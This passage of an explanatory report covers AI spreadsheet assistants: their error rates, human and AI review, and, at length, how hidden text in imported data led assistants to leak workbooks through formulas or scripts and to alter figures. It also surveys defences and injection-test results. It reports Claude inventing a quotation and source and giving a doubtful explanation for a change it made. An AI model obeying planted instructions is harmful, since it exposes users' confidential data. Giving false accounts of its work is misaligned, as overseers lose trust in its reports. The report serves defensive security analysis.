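The 10 percent of cells that Claude got wrong can't be compared with the human 3.9 percent. The benchmark checks the value in each cell, so one wrong formula also makes every cell that depends on it wrong. The human figure usually counts only the cell where the mistake began, and it comes from much smaller spreadsheets.

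Workbooks made by people might also score badly on MBABench-2.0. One of its criteria forbids fixed numbers inside formulas, and Powell's auditors often found such numbers in workbooks from real organisations.

Poeltl and colleagues give several reasons for not reporting how often people pass their test. They define a pass by what the work requires, not by how often a particular group passes. A human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. Even one reliable baseline would need several qualified people for each task, which is expensive when some tasks take more than a day. They also point out that their reference solutions show every task can be solved correctly.

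These are good reasons not to treat a single figure as the human level. But a manager choosing between an AI assistant and an analyst for a job needs to know how often the analyst would get it right. Several human baselines with stated conditions, such as a junior analyst who has one day and no reviewer, would be more useful than none.

In a fair comparison, people and assistants would get the same unpublished tasks, instructions and chance to ask questions. Graders would not know who had built each workbook. They would count each original error once and record how many cells it affected and how far it changed the results. The comparison would also measure the time and cost of review, and include repeated attempts by both people and assistants, because their results vary between attempts.

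OpenAI's GDPval comes closer than most tests to comparing AI assistants with professionals on spreadsheet work. Experts see an AI's work and a professional's on realistic tasks from many occupations and choose which they prefer. But Yen and colleagues count only five tasks in it that involve financial spreadsheets. A high overall score could come mostly from reports and presentations, and a separate score for five tasks would be very uncertain. An expert can also prefer the better of two workbooks when both contain errors. GDPval is therefore evidence about office work in general, and there is still no good public estimate of how assistants compare with professionals on spreadsheets.

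### How people review an assistant's work

People who inspect someone else's spreadsheet find only about 60 percent of its errors. Assistants could make errors easier to find by explaining each step, or harder to find by producing long, tidy workbooks that people trust too readily.

*TableTalk* (2025) studied a prototype assistant that builds spreadsheets in stages. Participants did little testing or debugging, and evaluators later found formula errors in workbooks made with both the prototype and the comparison tool. Some participants had trouble fixing the formulas because they didn't understand them.

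Asking users to approve a plan first might catch misunderstandings before they affect the workbook. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this at Microsoft in February 2026 with 24 people, who made budgets and schedules or analysed data about films and holidays. The assistant asked questions, showed a plan of up to seven steps and waited for the user to start it. Only ten people changed the first plan, and only two used the direct editing feature.

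People were much more willing to answer the assistant's questions. They answered 88 of 99, and these answers supplied 44 percent of their requirements. Since misreading is the most common cause of wrong answers in MBABench-2.0, a specific question such as "is this salary monthly or fortnightly?" may prevent more errors than a plan that needs approval. This is only a guess, because Kumar and colleagues compared the contents of the finished workbooks and did not count errors. Some users may also have left the plan unchanged because their answers had already made it right.

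Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tried involving users throughout the work. Their assistant, Pista, pauses after each important step, explains it, shows the formula and lets the user correct it. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one financial task and an ordinary assistant for another.

Sessions with Pista brought an average of 2.12 issues to light, compared with 1.75 for the ordinary assistant. That count includes some issues the software pointed out itself, and with so few people the difference could easily be chance. With Pista, people also explained in more detail what the assistant had done, but they completed only slightly more of the required subtasks, 53 percent compared with 50 percent with the ordinary assistant.

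Participants said that while using Pista they had noticed problems they would otherwise have missed. But one participant felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted it more. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people should take part in an assistant's decisions as it makes them, instead of reviewing a finished workbook. Their results support the claim that this helps people understand the work, but do not yet show that it makes the workbook more accurate.

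Neither of these 2026 experiments shows what share of an assistant's errors people catch, because neither reports how many errors there were to find. A better experiment would use real mistakes, as Aurigemma and Panko did. Researchers could collect workbooks containing an assistant's own errors, give them to professionals who know the original request, and count the errors they find.

Asking the assistant what went wrong is a poor substitute for checking. When Grossman and Hsu asked Claude why it had changed the number in the power company problem, it replied that the change made the calculation more stable. Grossman, an expert in this type of calculation, did not believe it, but thought a beginner might. On another occasion, Claude gave them a quotation from a news site and later admitted it had invented both the quotation and the source.

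### AI as an auditor

An AI could also check workbooks built by people or by other assistants. Thorne tested early-2025 models on spreadsheets with planted errors, including a simple profit and loss account for a chip factory. The weakest model found 2 of 12 errors and the strongest found all 12, so the choice of model mattered more than the decision to use AI.

The debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* are harder and more realistic, with workbooks that average 21 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected half of the affected cells but completely repaired only 12 percent of the workbooks. It corrected 87 percent of the cells with a wrong sign, the mistake that led Fidelity's Magellan fund to cancel a planned dividend, but only 18 percent of the cells whose formulas displayed an error such as #REF!. These errors are easy to see, but repairing one often means working out what the formula referred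 to before it broke.

Claude's 12 percent repair rate isn't directly comparable to the human figure of about 60 percent, which measures detection. Claude may have noticed errors it didn't repair, and an auditor can be useful without repairing everything. To compare detection rates, researchers would have to ask the models for a list of suspected errors and count the false alarms as well.

Studies of other financial documents had mixed results. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rarely raised false alarms on statements without errors, but were not reliable enough to work as auditors and did worse when a statement contained several errors. A low rate of false alarms would be an advantage over older checking software, which mostly flagged cells with nothing wrong. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that more recent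 models still struggled to find errors in the documents it tested. Those documents were not workbooks, so the results may not carry over to formulas spread across many sheets.

AI does much better when someone tells it exactly what to look for. The AI judge that audits workbooks in MBABench-2.0 agreed with experts on 96.4 percent of the criteria they both graded, and it caught nearly nine in ten of the faults the experts found. It caught almost 97 percent when Poeltl and colleagues planted one clear fault at a time, so tests with planted faults may make an AI auditor look better than it would be on real work.

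AI models can apparently grade agents from their own company fairly, at least with a fixed list of criteria. Poeltl and colleagues had Fable 5.1 regrade the work of three agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had already graded. Fable was slightly stricter, but the gap between the GPT and Claude agents stayed almost the same. Both models could still misread an instruction in the same way, in which case the second grading would only confirm the mistake.

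Ordinary software could do some of the checking. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes running a fixed analysis of the formulas in an assistant's workbook before the user sees it, and sending the workbook back for revision if it finds a problem. The paper reports no measured reduction in errors. Such a program could reliably find the #VALUE! errors that the "OK" cells concealed. It would not flag a formula that pays the full salary twice a month, because that formula runs without an error, so someone who knows what the employees should earn still has to read it.

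## Have AI assistants been turned against the workbooks they edit?

AI assistants have been turned against the workbooks they edit, but so far only in demonstrations. Since 2025, security researchers have used indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the assistant reads, to make assistants from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the finance company Ramp give up private data. Their published accounts mention no real victims.

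The accounts of three of these attacks come from PromptArmor, which benefits when AI tools look dangerous. *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, its account of one attack, ends with an advertisement for a service that monitors the AI tools a business buys. PromptArmor does not report how many attempts each attack took, so its accounts are good evidence that the attacks could work, but not of how often they would. In all three cases the vendor later changed its product, which suggests that the flaws were real.

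### Early attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, a flaw that the firm Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could have exploited it by sending an email, and so reached other emails, chats and spreadsheets. Microsoft told Fortune that it had already fixed the flaw and that its customers were unaffected.

A few months later, the researcher Adam Logue hid instructions for Copilot on several sheets of an Excel workbook. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* explains that when a user asked Copilot to summarise the workbook, it followed the hidden instructions and collected the user's recent emails instead. The emails left the company if the user then clicked a link. Logue reported this to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in September by removing the interactive links. Red Hot Cyber's *A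 serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) also covers the case.

Logue's workbook contained the instruction, but the stolen data came from the mailbox. A planted formula usually leaks data from open spreadsheets. An assistant can often read much more, so an instruction in a list of suppliers could lead to the theft of unrelated emails.

### Claude for Excel, November 2025

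PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack on Anthropic's side panel. PromptArmor documented the attack on 18 November 2025, when only a limited group of testers had the panel. In the demonstration, a user is building a financial model with confidential revenue, costs and projections. To compare these figures with the industry's, the user copies growth statistics from an outside source onto a separate sheet. The statistics contain hidden text meant for an AI assistant.

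The user then asked Claude to compare the two sets of figures and make a visualisation. Claude summarised the confidential model and put the summary into a formula that would send it to the attacker's server. It asked for permission first, but the approval prompt mentioned only a visualisation and a change to some cells, and didn't show the formula. Once the formula was in the sheet, Excel contacted the server, and the company's revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins appeared in the attacker's log.

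Excel has its own warning for workbooks that connect to the internet, but it did not appear here. The user had created the workbook on the same computer, so Excel treated it as trusted even though it contained untrusted data that had been pasted in. The Mark of the Web has the same limitation, because Windows attaches it to a file and not to cells copied from it.

In some tests, Claude also destroyed the evidence by accident. The formula was supposed to fetch a picture, which had not loaded when Claude checked the cell. Claude took this for an error and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart, but the formula had already sent the data out. Anyone who inspected the workbook later would have found the chart the user had asked for and no suspicious formula.

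Anthropic had already warned testers that prompt injection could lead to exfiltration. PromptArmor reports that after hearing about this attack, Anthropic added a warning for formulas that can contact the internet. The warning shows the whole formula. Anthropic also changed its documentation to explain the risk better. When the wider beta opened on 24 November, the panel used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, by default.

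PromptArmor tested the panel again and found the new model much harder to mislead, though not immune. Users could still choose the older Sonnet 4.5, and the same attack worked on it. The new warning did not appear every time, and it did not always show everything a formula would send. PromptArmor suspects that a language model controls when the warning appears, which would explain the inconsistency. These results are a year old, and Anthropic's help page now lists many risky functions that trigger approval prompts.

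### Ramp Sheets AI, March 2026

Ramp sells company payment cards and expense software, and its Sheets AI is an assistant much like Claude for Excel. PromptArmor tried nearly the same attack on it, again with a request to compare a confidential financial model with industry statistics from outside. Sheets AI could edit a spreadsheet without asking for approval, so the user didn't get even an uninformative prompt before it inserted a formula that sent the confidential figures to the attacker's server.

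PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and sent two reminders before Ramp confirmed on 14 March that it had received the report. Ramp said the delay happened because it was moving between disclosure programmes. On 16 March, it wrote that it had resolved the issue that day. Ramp doesn't say how in the reply that PromptArmor quotes, so outsiders can't tell whether it added an approval step, blocked formulas that contact the internet or did something else.

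Anthropic had already been dealing with a nearly identical flaw for three months when Ramp heard about its own. Vendors of spreadsheet assistants seem to be discovering this problem one at a time, as the developers of CSV exports did.

### Microsoft's Excel flaw, March 2026

On 10 March 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an advisory about CVE-2026-26144, a flaw in the version of Excel that it sells to large organisations. An attacker who exploited it could cause Copilot's Agent Mode to send data out over the network without the user clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and released an update the same day, which customers had to install. According to the advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw or was likely to.

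The advisory doesn't describe what the user would have been doing, which data an attacker could take or whether Copilot would normally have asked for approval. It classifies the flaw as cross-site scripting, in which software puts outside text into a web page without neutralising it, so that the text can run as code. Cross-site scripting is closely related to formula injection. The advisory doesn't mention prompt injection, so the attack may not have involved misleading the language model with words, and Copilot may only have been the route by which the data left.

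Other accounts add details that Microsoft does not give. *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a note from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that Copilot could trigger the attack by processing a file through a preview pane, but Microsoft's advisory rules out the preview pane as a route.

Official bodies don't agree on how serious the flaw was either. GCVE's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists two severity scores. Microsoft gave the flaw 7.5 out of 10, judging that an attack requires no action by the user, while NIST, the American standards agency, gave it 4.7, judging that it requires some. The day after the advisory came out, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. In late October, the forecasting system EPSS estimated about a 1.3 percent chance of exploitation over the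 following 30 days.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026

The most damaging demonstration involved OpenAI's panel for Google Sheets, which had more than 185,000 downloads in its first month. In PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, a user imported an outside data set and asked ChatGPT to help combine it with an internal financial model. Text hidden in the imported sheet led ChatGPT to run a script that an attacker controlled. The script had all the permissions the user had given the panel, which extended well beyond the open workbook.

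The script sent the financial model to the attacker's server. The model contained a link to a budget workbook, so the script took that too, looked for more links and continued until it had 12 workbooks. The user had turned off automatic edits, which should make ChatGPT ask before it changes anything, but the script ran without approval. The stop button had no effect on a script that had already started.

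The attacker could also use such a script to edit the user's workbooks, show a fake login window or cover the ChatGPT panel with an imitation. Any request the user typed into the imitation would go to the attacker, who could then ask them to reconnect their other accounts.

One reader of the disclosure objected that the attack manipulated the user more than the model, because the user in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow a step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. Asking an assistant to follow an outsider's instructions does make the attack easier. But the user wanted to update a financial model, which gave ChatGPT no reason to send workbooks to a stranger. Suppliers and consultants also often send instructions with their templates, so asking for help with them is fairly normal.

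PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May and received an automated reply. It followed up on 12 and 18 May and published its findings on 25 May, 17 days after the first report. Researchers usually give a vendor 90 days, although OpenAI's silence made a longer wait seem less useful. After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team replied that the company's disclosure process had missed the report.

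OpenAI then removed the model's ability to write Apps Script code and said this should eliminate the risk to users of the Sheets panel. It also promised to reconsider how it isolates the panel and to review similar functions in its other products. Anthropic had kept the risky formulas and improved the approval prompt. OpenAI's fix doesn't depend on users reading a prompt, but it also prevents ChatGPT from writing harmless scripts in the panel.

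### Altered figures

An attacker may prefer to change a company's figures rather than steal them. Måløy (2026) reported in *Context Collapse, Part 3* that text hidden in a document could make Copilot in Word change the financial figures in a report it was drafting. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the new file, so the attack could spread when a colleague reused that file.

Microsoft has released two fixes since Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported the problem on 6 March 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the April fix stopped the original attack but not a reworded one, and Måløy defeated the July fix, an upgrade to a newer model, within a day. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying it had "addressed the findings". But the attack still worked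 when Måløy published on 28 July, as Constantin's *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (2026) also reported.

Both statements can be true if Microsoft meant the particular attacks it had received, since Måløy was writing about the whole type of attack. By early December, Microsoft did not appear to have announced a fix for the whole type.

To steal data, an attacker has to get it out of the workbook, which usually requires a web request or a script. Software can block, warn about or at least record both. Altering a figure requires no outside connection, and people use the assistant to change cells anyway. A warning about internet access, like the one Anthropic added, would therefore not appear if an assistant changed 4 percent to 6 percent in a loan calculation.

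Altered figures can also pass for honest errors. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures. If revenue of 80, costs of 60 and profit of 20 become 40, 30 and 10, the profit is still revenue minus costs and the margin is still 25 percent. A reader who checks only whether the figures fit together will find nothing wrong. Someone who compares them with the original records can find the change, but will probably blame the assistant or a colleague before suspecting an attack.

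An attacker might need to change only one input in a spreadsheet to alter many results. None of the spreadsheet demonstrations tested this directly. PromptArmor says its script could also edit the user's workbooks, but it demonstrates only theft in detail. The Word result makes the same harm plausible in Excel, although Copilot may behave differently in the two programs.

A company usually can't undo data theft, because the attacker still has the data. A wrong figure does no harm until someone relies on it, so checking a report before it goes out can still prevent the damage. But if other reports have already drawn on it, someone has to find and correct each of them. TechRadar reports that Måløy suggested files made with AI should carry a record of their sources and the model's edits. Such a record would help people trace which files an attack had reached, though it wouldn't stop the attack.

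False information can also spread through an assistant's summaries. Måløy found that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook show the wrong meeting times in a daily summary or report a cyberattack that was not happening. According to iTnews, Microsoft has a fix, but it works only if the organisation turns on a setting that labels outside senders.

### What is new compared with formulas and macros

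In most of the spreadsheet demonstrations, the last step of the attack used a familiar spreadsheet feature. Claude and Ramp's assistant both leaked data through a formula that contacted a web address, as in Kettle's attack of 2014. ChatGPT leaked it through a script, Google's equivalent of a macro.

Unlike an injected formula, which starts with an equals sign or another character that an exporter can look for, the hidden text in the Claude and Ramp cases was ordinary language. Excel would have treated it as text whatever an exporter did to it, and there was no formula until the assistant wrote one.

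This also means the attacker needs to know less about the workbook. Someone who plants a formula in an order form has to guess which cells of the export will contain something valuable. PromptArmor's attacker left that to Claude, which read the workbook, picked out the important figures and summarised them.

The ChatGPT case is closer to macro malware. The attacker controlled the script that took the workbooks, and ChatGPT ran it after an ordinary request for help. Attackers who used macros usually had to trick the victim into running them, but this attacker didn't have to persuade the user to allow anything unusual.

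Måløy's attack resembles the macro viruses of the 1990s, which spread because people shared their work. But his hidden text contains no program, so removing every macro from the file would not remove it. The text also does nothing until someone uses the document with Copilot, though Copilot can find the document in the user's online storage without the user choosing it.

Fixes for these attacks are harder to verify than fixes for formula injection. If a developer changes an export so that =10-4 stays text, one test will show whether Excel still calculates it. But if an attack fails after a vendor upgrades a language model, the test shows only that this wording failed on this model. Microsoft's April fix passed such a test and then failed against different wording.

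Måløy argues that the problem lies in how the models work. An assistant has to read a document to judge whether it contains an attack, and by then the text has already influenced the judgement. A separate program could inspect the document first, but to recognise a well-disguised attack it would need to be about as capable as the assistant, and it could be misled in the same way. This argument is a strong reason to doubt that better detection alone will be enough, but it doesn't apply to fixes like OpenAI's, which remove a misled model's means of doing harm.

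Microsoft's Excel flaw doesn't fit this comparison well. If it was an ordinary failure to neutralise code, as its classification suggests, a software update could fix it, as with any older Excel flaw. The assistant would then have made the consequences worse, but would not have been the source of the flaw.

### Evidence of real victims

Researchers kept finding ways to attack Copilot through the rest of 2026. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes a flaw, published in June, that could let a link make Copilot search for a user's data and send it out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. In August, Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) described using a malicious document to gain continuing control of a Copilot session. Lahav works for Rubrik,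 which also sells security products.

In December, the security group Cato AI Labs published three attacks under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a malicious email sits in the inbox until the user asks Copilot something ordinary and Copilot retrieves it. The user doesn't need to open the email. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November. EchoLeak had also arrived by email eighteen months earlier, so fixing one flaw of this type didn't prevent others.

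The published accounts give little sign that criminals have used any of these attacks:

| Disclosure | How the attack arrived | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Microsoft said customers were unaffected |
| Logue's attack on Copilot, October 2025 | Excel workbook | No victim reported |
| Claude for Excel, November 2025 | Data copied into a workbook | No victim reported |
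| Excel flaw, March 2026 | Not explained in the advisory | Microsoft and CISA recorded no exploitation |
| Ramp Sheets AI, March 2026 | Imported data | No victim reported |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026 | Imported sheet | No victim reported |
| Copilot link flaw, June 2026 | Link | ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation |
| Copilot in Word, July 2026 | Document | No victim reported |
| ChatMate, August 2026 | Document | No victim reported |
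| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Cato AI Labs knew of none |

A lack of reported victims is weaker evidence than a search that found none. A vendor can search its own records for signs of an attack, but PromptArmor doesn't say in its accounts whether Anthropic, Ramp or OpenAI did so. A victim may also fail to notice the attack. In the Claude demonstration, the user got a chart while the data was sent out in an ordinary web request. If an attacker changed a figure, the company might correct it as a mistake and never report it.

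Criminals also had little time and few targets for exploiting the spreadsheet flaws. PromptArmor documented its attack on Claude for Excel while the product was still in a limited test, and published its findings on OpenAI's Sheets panel about a month after the panel became available. Most of these products run on the vendor's servers, so vendors can change them for everyone at once. The old equation editor flaw, by contrast, remained useful to attackers for years after Microsoft fixed it.

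This may not last, since attackers also took years to make heavy use of the one-click macro button. They never used formula injection through exports as heavily, but prompt injection is probably more attractive to criminals because they can email a document to a chosen victim. They still have to hope that the victim uses an assistant on it.

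## Which older defences still work when an AI assistant edits the workbook?

Defences that limit what a workbook can do still work when an AI assistant edits it. Defences that depend on recognising a dangerous entry, or on knowing where a file came from, become much less effective. Hardly any security measure helps against a changed figure, so people have to catch it as they would an honest mistake, by checking the finished workbook.

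| Defence | Against formulas and macros | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralising entries | Works, but can damage real data | Doesn't work on sentences; software can still check the formulas an assistant writes |
| Marking files by origin | Very effective against emailed macros | Lost when a user pastes outside data into a trusted workbook |
| Approval prompts | Weak when one click is enough | Weak unless they are rare and show the whole action |
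| Removing capabilities | Effective, but breaks honest uses | Effective against theft, but the assistant must still be able to edit cells |
| Limiting network access | Stops formulas from sending data out | Stops theft by the same route, but not altered figures |
| Testing the finished workbook | Finds some errors | Finds some errors, including altered figures if the tester has the original records |

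### Why a sentence can't be neutralised like a formula

Neutralising works even on formulas the developer has never seen, because Excel recognises a formula by its first characters. But an instruction to an AI assistant can take any form, such as an order, a polite request, a note claiming that the finance director always wants a copy sent to an outside address, or any of these in another language. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" misses any instruction worded differently.

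David C set out this problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website's form. Developers can prevent it with a parameterised query, a command written in advance with a gap for the visitor's data. If the command is "find the customer named ___", the database treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command to delete every customer.

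A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next word or part of a word from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's request, and they can label outside material as data or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection.

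David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. Designers should assume the model will sometimes be tricked and use ordinary software, not another language model, to limit what the assistant can do. If the remaining risk is too high, they shouldn't use a language model for that job.

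The best reply to this pessimism is that models have become much harder to mislead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran with the company's own protections. Like a spam filter, a safeguard can be useful without being perfect. The result makes the size of the remaining risk a question for testing, though it doesn't refute the argument that models lack a firm boundary between instructions and data.

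Some older defences still work. A column that accepts only numbers or dates can't hold a sentence that instructs the assistant, so an importer can safely pass on those columns and leave out the comments. However, the numbers may still be wrong, and people often use an assistant because they want it to read the comments. Software can also check the formulas an assistant writes. A formula that contacts the internet has to use a function Excel recognises, so a fixed rule can block it before it enters the sheet, whatever sentence led the assistant to write it.

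### How well current models resist

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, reports two different tests of coding and office agents. The security company Gray Swan ran the first, a benchmark it created with British and American government institutes and AI developers. It has 37 scenarios in which a hidden instruction is meant to make an agent do serious harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, all of which had worked on several models.

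In the second test, a program called Shade made 200 attempts to mislead Claude in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran this test with and without its probes, which inspect outside material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Benchmark: success in 1 attempt | Benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Shade, no probes: successful attempts | Shade, with probes: successful attempts | Shade, with probes: scenarios broken |
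|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |

These results are for models that reason before they answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on the benchmark among other companies' models, with attackers misleading it within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time. For most of the others, the rate was between 24 and 53 percent. Claude ran without its probes, while the other companies' public services may have had extra protection, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude in that respect. Safety filters passed 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model, but attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both.

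Fable 5.1 did far worse against Shade than on the benchmark, mainly because Shade had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Real attackers usually can't practise on a company's exact set-up, and repeated attempts may get them noticed, so the Shade results are closer to a worst case.

The benchmark figures also depend on the list of attacks. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for Opus 5, while the later September report gave 4.8 percent. The September tests included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains much of the increase, though other details of the test had changed too.

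A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Without probes, Shade broke 31 of the 40 scenarios when the assistant ran on Fable 5.1, but only seven when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. A company that chooses an assistant by how well it builds workbooks may therefore choose one that is easier to mislead.

OpenAI's models also resist most attacks in the company's own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August, and about 3 percent against two related models. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. The rate for hidden attacks is the relevant one for a workbook from a supplier.

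These tests differ too much from Anthropic's to rank the two companies, and both now have newer models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, describes GPT-6 Astra as more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The tests are only indirect evidence about spreadsheets because they cover coding, browsing and other agent work. A side panel in Excel has its own functions and safeguards, which may make it easier or harder to attack.

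### Why a low failure rate still matters

Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a price list and sends it to 1,000 companies, and someone at each company asks an assistant to work on it. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 - 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

On average, one company in 1,000 would lose data. At the 2.05 percent success rate that Shade achieved against Fable 5.1 with probes, about 20 would. The criminal pays almost nothing for the 980 or so failed attempts, and may learn from them.

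Real attempts may not be independent. If every attempt by Shade on the unprotected Fable 5.1 had a 9.26 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken every scenario, but nine of the 40 were never broken. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others. A company that gives an assistant the same vulnerable task every day could be at far greater risk than the average suggests, while another company might never have a problem.

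In the experiment by Gutfleisch and colleagues, 17 of 36 participants enabled a macro from a phishing email, so an assistant that resists 98 percent of planted instructions may be better than many employees at stopping attacks. But the assistant also reads hidden text that an employee would never see, and can act on it within seconds.

### Outside data in a trusted workbook

Microsoft's block on macros relied on a mark that Windows attaches to files from the internet. The attack on Claude for Excel showed that this kind of protection fails when a user pastes outside data into a trusted workbook, because the mark isn't copied with the cells.

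David C describes a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that could replace the file mark. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads a web shop's customer comments would then have no access to the company's email, because the customers have none.

This rule is awkward to apply to a workbook. Customers can't edit the company's accounts, so a strict version would stop the assistant from changing any cell in those accounts after it read one customer's comment. A looser version could let it edit the cells the user had selected but not contact the internet. Either way, the software would have to track which cells contain outside content, including those where a formula joins a customer's comment to an internal note.

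If the panel instead treated all cell contents as data, it would ignore the real instructions that people often put in cells, and it would be useless for work that depends on them. A budget template may explain how each department should fill it in, and the tasks in MBABench-2.0 begin with a workbook of instructions. The assistant needs to follow a template's instruction to enter costs in thousands but reject an instruction to send those costs to a stranger. It can't tell the two apart by origin alone if both came from the same supplier.

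### Approval prompts and removed capabilities

Approval prompts have the same weaknesses as the old macro warnings. Users approve them out of habit if most are false alarms, and can't judge an action the prompt doesn't show. *Use Claude in Excel*, an Anthropic help page from early 2026, lists STOCKHISTORY, which fetches share prices, and TRANSLATE among the functions that trigger a prompt. An analyst who uses these every day may approve dozens of harmless actions before a harmful one appears.

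A fixed rule could make the prompts rarer and more informative. For example, the program could allow share prices from Microsoft's service without a prompt, but show the full address and the cells involved whenever a formula would send company data somewhere new. Because the rule would check the formula, an attacker couldn't avoid it by rewording the planted text. But it wouldn't trigger a prompt when the assistant changed an ordinary number for a bad reason.

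Some vendors use software to make part of this decision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now pairs its probes by default with a classifier, a program that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both. This avoids the problem of people clicking out of habit, but the classifier can misclassify actions, so it isn't equivalent to a rule about which addresses Excel may contact.

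Removing a capability, as OpenAI did with script writing, is more reliable than a prompt, though honest users lose the feature too. A vendor also can't remove every capability, because an assistant has to change cells to edit a workbook.

Microsoft documented an earlier version of its COPILOT cell function that could see only the request and the cells the user pointed to. It had no access to the internet, other files or the rest of the workbook, so a planted instruction could still have caused a wrong answer, but little else. *COPILOT Function*, a later version of Microsoft's help page, says the function could search the web, which gave it a connection to the outside.

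Microsoft withdrew the function in September 2026. Existing answers have stayed in workbooks as stored values, but Microsoft says a cell shows a #NAME? error when it recalculates. A report could therefore look complete when an employee opens it, then lose its summaries after someone edits the source data. This could happen years after the withdrawal, because workbooks can stay in use that long.

### Cutting off the way out

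Data theft needs a route out of the company, so limiting network access works even if the assistant has already been misled. *Silent Egress* (2026) gives a good reason not to rely on the assistant's replies to reveal an attack. In a local test set-up, a malicious web page caused an agent to make an unwanted network request about 89 percent of the time while the agent's reply to the user looked normal. Checks on the reply text missed 95 percent of the successful attacks.

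Network monitoring did better in the same tests and raised no false alarms in the control runs. But a monitor that checks each request separately can miss data sent out in small pieces. Splitting the data made the attack less reliable and cut one measure of leakage by 73 percent, but the attack was still possible. A company that blocks unknown addresses doesn't have to recognise the data, though it will also block legitimate new sites, such as a new supplier's.

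OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, applies this idea. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it doesn't contact the live site. The mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis or fetching images from the web. Users can still upload their own files.

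In the blog post *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) approves of the new mode because its rules are fixed and no language model evaluates them. An attack of this kind needs private data, material from an outsider and a way to send the data out. Willison argues that the last of these is by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. But the mode's existence also implies that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

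Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that most users don't need it. The history of macro settings suggests few will turn it on. Users of personal accounts can also switch it off for a single chat, and may do so as soon as a task needs a live website.

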